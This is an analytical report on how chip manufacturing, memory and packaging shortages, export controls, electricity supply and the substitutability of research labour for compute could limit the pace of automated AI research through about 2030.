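Between late 2025 and 2026, most AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which fits more transistors into the same area than the previous one. Phone and PC makers had not yet moved to the next process in large numbers, so their chips and AI chips competed for the same factories. Samsung and Intel were too far behind to take much of the work. Customers also can't switch manufacturers quickly, because they usually settle chip projects one to three years in advance.

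TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has nearly 20 factories under construction and is converting older 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026). Equipment for the new factories is scarce. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, and delivery times had grown from between three and six months to as long as eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Customers of ASML, the largest maker of such equipment, were already looking to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

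Chip packaging has been in short supply since 2023, and estimates differ on how soon that will end. Tom's Hardware cites industry figures that put TSMC's capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Capacity would more than double in a year under the first set of figures and grow by about 41% a year under the second.

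The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. On the slower path, TSMC would reach that capacity only around the end of 2027. DIGITIMES also forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators for 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Together, these forecasts imply roughly ten accelerators per wafer, so a shortfall of 10,000 wafers a month would mean about 100,000 fewer accelerators a month.

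Newer designs are harder to package and test. They combine more processors and memory in a larger package, so fewer fit on a wafer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. TSMC can make advanced processors at its factory in Arizona, but it has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging.

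### Memory until 2030

The memory shortage may last longer than the others. South Korea's SK Hynix holds about 57% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. In March 2026, the chairman of its parent group said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). SK Hynix itself warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030. It had already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

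Memory makers gain when customers expect a shortage, because those customers sign long contracts at high prices. But Nvidia, which knows the market well, is spending as though it believes the forecast. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Investors are less confident, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since mid-2026, partly on fears that AI spending would slow. A fall in demand could end the shortage well before new factories add enough supply to end it.

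Memory makers have already moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), leaving less for phones and PCs. Larger increases in supply depend on new plants, few of which will produce much before 2028. The dates for TSMC come from UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

| New plant | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | Logic wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
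| SK Hynix, Cheongju | HBM packaging and testing | Completion at end of 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan | 3-nanometre wafers | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, second Japanese factory | 3-nanometre wafers | 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | Silicon layers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | Memory | By 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | HBM | 2028 |

Assembling chips into servers is much faster. Nvidia says its largest customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. The servers still need a building with enough electricity.

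### How many AI chips exist

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. An H100-equivalent is enough AI chips to match the peak computing speed of one H100. About 16 million of these were in operation at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

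OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the working chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together, the five used about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents.

The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13.3 million that year. Adding 2.5 times as much in 2026, or about 33 million, would bring the stock to about 53 million. If sales then stopped growing, the stock would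 still rise by about 63% in 2027 and 38% in 2028, before allowing for chips that wear out.

H100-equivalents are a better measure of capacity for training than for text generation, which depends heavily on memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The supply of computing power for automated researchers and reinforcement-learning rollouts may therefore be growing faster than the supply for training experiments.

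### Growing by taking a larger share

Because the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI chips, any one of them can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The time until a laboratory reaches a given share is:

years = log(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ log(laboratory's growth ÷ stock's growth)

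Suppose that a laboratory starts with 12.5% of the stock and grows fourfold a year while the stock grows threefold. Its share rises by a third each year, to 16.7%, 22.2%, 29.6% and 39.5%, and passes 50% after 4.8 years. The result depends heavily on the two growth rates:

| Laboratory's yearly growth | Stock's yearly growth | Years from 12.5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 |
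| 4 times | 2 times | 2.0 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 3.4 |

In the 4.8-year case, the laboratory ends up with about 800 times as much computing power as it started with, compared with 200 times if it had only kept pace with the industry. The extra factor of four comes from increasing its share of the world's chips from an eighth to half, a gain it can make only once.

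Several laboratories can't all increase their computing power faster than the world's stock of AI chips grows for long. If the five largest started with 38% of the stock and each grew fourfold a year while the stock grew threefold, they would need every AI chip in the world in a little over three years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders can no longer increase their share of the stock, fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

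Most of the chips that the laboratories don't use are in use elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They use some of it to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and rent out much of the rest, so a laboratory that wants these chips has to outbid other users. Rental rates normally fall as chips age. But Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, customers who renewed multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate by November 2026.

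### Export controls

Chinese developers have access to far fewer chips because the United States bans sales of its most advanced ones to China. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

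Some Nvidia chips still reach China legally. The company shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, though its forecast for the next quarter includes none. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

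On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access to American AI chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes its main terms. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

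The threshold restricts large training runs much more than small experiments. In a month, 750 H100s could train about 6,400 copies of the billion-parameter model from the earlier example. They could repeat all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in less than six days. But a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 13 months at 40% utilisation. How much the rule slows automated AI research in China therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models.

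### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long more capable AI would be delayed by slower growth in computing power. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

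In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a number that rises as methods improve. A in turn depends on E, the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly more experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that:

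growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Methods therefore keep improving at a steady rate only while research compute keeps growing. With a few further assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

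Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them would come after the slowdown.

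As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in each family share the same methods. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top. When the team allowed for this levelling off, the forecast delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

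The model's main weakness is its assumption that only compute limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, while the number of automated researchers could grow much faster. With their figures, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold, if labour can replace compute as easily as the appendix assumes.

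Past data can't settle this, because compute and research staff grew together. In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, although shortages of compute or data might end it early.

### Faster than a factory

Better software can make existing chips more productive long before a new factory opens. If AI researchers found a way to train models with half the compute, a developer could install the new code on its GPUs within days and then run twice as many experiments on them. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this would have been like gaining another 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By contrast, TSMC's new factory in Tainan will not start production until 2028, and even at recent rates of growth, the world's stock of AI chips takes eight or nine months to double.

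Finding the improvement may take months of GPU time, and customers benefit only after the developer has trained a new model with it. AI researchers might also design better chips, but producing them would still mean waiting for the same wafers, memory and packaging as everyone else.

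## How does electricity limit AI research?

Electricity could limit AI research in two ways. Experiments might use so much energy that researchers can't afford it, or a data centre might not get enough power to run its chips. Energy is the total amount of electricity used, measured in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours (MWh). Power is the rate at which a site uses it, measured in kilowatts or megawatts (MW). One GPU working for 20,000 hours uses as much energy as 20,000 GPUs working for one hour, but the single GPU needs about 1.4 kilowatts, roughly as much as a small electric heater, while the 20,000 GPUs need 28 MW.

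### The electricity bill

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, treat cooling as a separate factor in the formula for energy:

kilowatt-hours = GPU-hours × kilowatts per GPU with its server × cooling overhead

A data centre's cooling overhead is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The American average was 1.59 in 2020, while Google's data centre in Iowa had 1.11, so the same experiment would have used 43% more electricity in an average American data centre than in Google's.

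ASI-Arch's architecture search took 20,000 GPU-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including server and cooling, it used about 28 MWh of electricity. That electricity costs about $2,200 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $40,000 to rent the GPUs at $2 an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the search by less than 6%.

Electricity was a similarly small share of computing costs in older projects. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) analyzed the logs of a six-month language project that ran 4,789 training jobs and used about 240,000 GPU-hours. They estimated that the electricity cost $9,870 and that renting equivalent computing power would cost $103,000 to $350,000.

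For a large company, waiting for power costs far more than the power itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates assumes $38 billion of investment for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The electricity to run and cool that equipment at full power for a year would cost about $840 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the servers last four years, they lose about $1.6 billion in value every three months, even when idle. A company with idle servers would therefore gain by paying several times the usual price for electricity if that got the servers running sooner.

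### How an estimate came out 88 times too high

Strubell and colleagues also estimated that Google's architecture search for the Evolved Transformer, a network for machine translation, used 656 MWh and caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues later put the true figures at 7.5 MWh and 3.2 tonnes.

Both teams started from the same 979 million training steps, spread over 15,000 candidate designs, but they disagreed about how much computation each step took. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step trained a large transformer on eight of Nvidia's P100 GPUs, for a total of 2.2 million GPU-hours. The Google researchers had actually searched with a smaller transformer as a proxy, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and had processed an eighth as much text per step. These differences made Strubell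 and colleagues' estimate almost 19 times too high.

The rest of the gap came from the equipment. Google had used its own TPU v2 chips, which did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as P100 GPUs. Cooling and other overhead multiplied its energy use by 1.10, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed 1.58. The search took 32,633 chip-hours at 208 watts per chip, which comes to 7.5 MWh with overhead included.

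Strubell and colleagues' table also listed the search as taking 32,623 hours on a TPU, which was almost exactly right. But they had no public figures for the chip's power use, so they calculated emissions only for the GPU version. Patterson's team included the researchers who had run the search, so it had the records and also an interest in showing that the search was efficient.

Some press reports also wrongly counted the whole search as part of training one model. Google reused the design it found in its chatbot Meena, whose training took 232 MWh, 31 times as much as the search. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the better design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions in that training run, about 15 times what the search caused.

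The higher estimate is still roughly right for a search that has to test every candidate at full size on P100s in an average data centre.

### How much power one site needs

The table shows the power needed to finish different kinds of work in 30 days on H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each. The last three rows assume 40% utilisation.

| Work | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's search | 28 | 0.04 MW |
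| 1,000 models with 1 billion parameters | 117 | 0.16 MW |
| One training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,800 | 14 MW |
| One training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 980,000 | 1,400 MW |

An ordinary commercial building could power ASI-Arch's search, but no data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) could finish the largest run in a month on H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ranks first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, or roughly 1,240 MW including cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW, about as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

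The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Power may not keep up. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, about 2.2 times New Carlisle's present power capacity. At the recent rate, computing capacity would grow about sixfold in the same 18 months. Growth at the largest site will therefore slow unless chips do nearly three times as much computation per watt by then, or someone expands an existing project faster than planned.

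### Why power arrives late

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that their consumption will roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects consumption at AI-focused data centres, which grew 50% in 2025, to triple by 2030. Despite record investment, the IEA has barely changed its projection since 2025, because shortages of electrical equipment and advanced chips make much faster growth unlikely.

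Analysts disagree about whether the United States lacks electricity or merely the means to deliver it. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study that found the existing power system has room for far more data centres.

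Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. But a data centre can use that capacity only once it has a substation and perhaps a new transmission line. Dominion Energy, the utility for the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large new sites there could wait up to seven years for a connection. A developer can construct the building and install the chips in far less time.

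Some developers therefore build their own gas-fired power plants. American projects for on-site gas power at data centres total 47 gigawatts, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). Only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030.

On-site plants need spare generators because they have no grid to fall back on when one breaks down. They also have to follow sudden changes in demand, because the servers in an AI data centre can raise or lower their power use by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the site needs, so a 1,000 MW data centre would need 1,300 to 1,700 MW of generation, plus grid-style equipment to match. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, so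 on-site power may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

### The pause in Texas

Political decisions can also delay data centres' access to power. In August 2026, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres and ordered an audit of every project in the queue. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts, as Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met.

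Most of these projects will probably never be built. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes the head of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Developers may request connections in several places and build in only one. A 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose duplicate requests. The queue is therefore a poor forecast of demand, but the grid operator still has to sort through it to tell which projects need new lines.

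On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to withhold permits until the audit was complete, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). This affected even developers who planned to avoid the grid, because gas turbines need air-pollution permits. Diesel backup generators, which most data centres have, need them too.

Texas's environmental regulator resumed normal reviews of data centre permits on 16 November, and the first permit apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. This does not resolve the pause on grid connections, which Abbott ordered for the length of the audit. ERCOT plans to report its findings on 10 December and discuss them with regulators a week later, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa,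 who has promised a moratorium on data centres once she takes office in January, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

The pause mainly threatens future growth. OpenAI's Abilene site kept expanding through the autumn, and Epoch AI estimates that its last two buildings came online around 1 November. But a laboratory that had counted on a new Texas site for 2028 may have to find power elsewhere.

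### Moving experiments to where the power is

Small experiments are easy to spread across sites. The table's 1,000 models, with one billion parameters each, can each train on a single server without communicating with the others. A laboratory could split them among ten sites, each needing only 16 kilowatts for a month. The sites don't have to be near customers either. Generating synthetic data and running AI researchers are similarly easy to divide, since models at different sites can generate text without waiting for one another.

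A single large training run is much harder to split. Normally, groups of chips work on different text and then combine their changes to the parameters before any group starts the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each step requires sending about 200 gigabytes. This would take 16 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, possibly longer than the step itself.

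Researchers have reduced this traffic by combining the changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before combining its changes with the others'. If a step takes 10 seconds, the 16-second transfer adds only 0.3% to the training time. DiLoCo matched ordinary training with eight copies, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with GPUs on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works for the largest models.

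Researchers can also delay experiments until more electricity is available. Patterson and colleagues report that Google began in 2020 to shift work such as training to hours when carbon-free power was plentiful. The same flexibility could help a data centre connect to the grid sooner. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to sites that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A research site that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose only 1.1% of its GPU time, whereas one that waited three years for an unrestricted connection would have no GPU time during those years. Researchers can save a partly trained model and continue later, but a company can't delay its customers' requests until the grid has more power to spare.

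Spreading work across different sites and hours relieves local shortages, but it does not reduce the total power needed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, which would have needed about 2,400 MW if it had all come from H100s, regardless of their location. If a laboratory has to confirm its best ideas in very large models, it also still needs a few very large sites.

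### More computation per watt

A site with a fixed power supply can run twice as many experiments if its chips do twice as much computation per watt. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a useful baseline because Patterson and colleagues obtained the measured speed and power of its chips from the company. Training it in 2020 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and 1,287 MWh on Nvidia V100s. The same computation on H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 310 MWh, or 4.2 times less. Nvidia released the two chips five years apart, so computation per watt rose by about 33% a year. At the 23% utilisation of the *LinMix* experiments, the total gain would be only 2.4-fold.

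Manufacturers' specifications are a poor guide to such gains. Patterson and colleagues found that the theoretical maximum computation per watt was 3.5 times what GPUs achieved in practice, and 1.6 times what Google's TPUs achieved. On paper, the V100 GPU was 1.5 times as efficient as Google's TPU v3, but in training the TPU was twice as efficient.

The IEA reports a much faster improvement: the energy needed for a fixed AI task falls at least tenfold a year. This includes gains from smaller models and better software as well as better chips. Meanwhile, users have moved on to reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

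If AI data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, as the IEA projects, and chips' computation per kilowatt-hour rises another 4.2-fold over the same five years, the world's AI computing power could grow about 12.6-fold. That is 66% a year, much slower than the tripling in 2025. Doubling computing power every year would require computation per kilowatt-hour to rise almost 11-fold. Newer chips may improve faster than the H100 did, partly by using less precise arithmetic, and the IEA's projection may be too low. But the gap is large enough that electricity could slow the growth of computing power even after the shortages of memory and packaging ease.

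AI research can itself increase the useful work done per watt. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) describes Primer, a network that an architecture search found in 2021. Primer matched the original transformer's quality and was 4.2 times as fast. If the chips drew the same power, this speedup saved as much energy as replacing V100s with H100s.

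## Could more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of chips?

If a company's chips and electricity stopped growing, its research labour could still grow, because every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could support an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. But the AI researchers would share a fixed number of GPUs for experiments, so the gain depends on how far more thinking can replace experiments.

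### Labour, compute and the ceiling

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common one for AI research is:

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. Each equals 1 at today's level. The weight a measures the importance of compute and should roughly match compute's present share of research spending.

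The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers' wages double and the price of compute stays the same, a company that wants the cheapest mix will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is four times as much if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, because compute is then a poor replacement for researchers. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

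For complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour and compute still at 1, only the compute term remains, and research effort cannot pass a ceiling:

ceiling = a^(1/ρ) = (1 ÷ a)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows research effort, relative to today's, when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
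|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |

The elasticity has a modest effect on how much the first tenfold increase in labour helps, but an enormous effect on how much further increases help. We may therefore learn little from the first useful AI researchers about what millions of them could do.

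Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceilings fall from 2, 5 and 512 to 1.5, 2.6 and 38.

### When would progress keep speeding up?

A high ceiling allows fast progress, but ideas also become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects. In the notation used earlier for slower compute growth, where A stands for the quality of methods:

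growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β

As before, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, while λ now measures the effect of all research effort, not just experiments. Better methods also make AI researchers cheaper to run, so labour grows with A even though the number of chips does not. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether R^λ grows faster than A^β:

| Elasticity | Research effort as methods improve | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
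|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off at the ceiling | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Grows like A^(1 − a) | (1 − a) × λ > β |
| Above 1 | Eventually grows like A | λ > β |

The condition in the top row holds only if ideas become easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off runaway progress.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of λ ÷ β from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Any value above 1 is enough if labour and compute are substitutes. In that case, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back. But at an elasticity of exactly 1 with equal weights, λ ÷ β would have to exceed 2, which is higher than all of the central estimates.

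Progress can still speed up temporarily when the elasticity is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, a more favourable ratio of about 2.7. With equal weights on labour and compute, progress would speed up until labour had grown about 100-fold if the elasticity were 0.9, but only 3.3-fold if it were 0.7. After that, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would outweigh the contribution of extra researchers.

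### Four companies and two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year (though the periods they list add up to 25). If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the formula above implies:

log(compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

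The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data. The team took wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements, and used GPU rental rates as the price of compute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

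But a billion operations bought a much larger fraction of a leading model's training run in 2016 than in 2024. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full run predicts the result well enough, x is 1,000. In this model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of its 95% range is only about 0.7 after allowing for errors in the data. Frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to staff because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests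 that they could not easily use people instead.

If the elasticity is zero, doubling the number of researchers would add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments also rose. Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out self-sustaining acceleration if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow that way.

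### The one-third assumption

Neither estimate uses direct data on research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year.

Wu's later breakdown with Denain suggests this is wrong. It puts final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which leaves $9.40 for other work per dollar spent on final runs. Whitfill and Wu's training figures are for known models, so their ratio implies only 33 cents for other work per dollar. Some of the $9.40 paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. The gap in experimental FLOP is therefore smaller than the 28-fold gap in dollars, but probably still large.

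If the true ratio was higher but never changed, the error would not affect the estimated elasticities, because it would change only the constant in the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time, because they in effect assume that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI cover only one year, so they can't be used to test this assumption.

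The assumption also weakens one argument for the second model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the result, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute put part of the quantity they wanted to explain on both sides of the equation. This could have lowered the estimate even if the first model was right.

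An experiment inside an AI company would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute teams get, possibly using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Epoch AI's case that compute will bind

Without good data from AI companies, Epoch AI turned to other industries. It argued that inputs to production are often complements and that AI research is likely to be similar. Its main example was a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, such as machines. At that value, Epoch AI wrote, acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

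Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He says economic estimates generally imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times today's speed. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He reasons that unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failures early, optimise every piece of software involved and run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

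The savings described in earlier sections suggest that a ceiling of 5 may be too low. Better utilisation might triple the number of experiments, stopping weak runs early might allow 50% more, and more reliable small tests might cut the large trials needed per success by about two-thirds. Together, these would amount to a 13-fold gain, but that figure is optimistic because the savings come from different settings and would overlap. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, and each success would still need one large trial even if small tests were perfect. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

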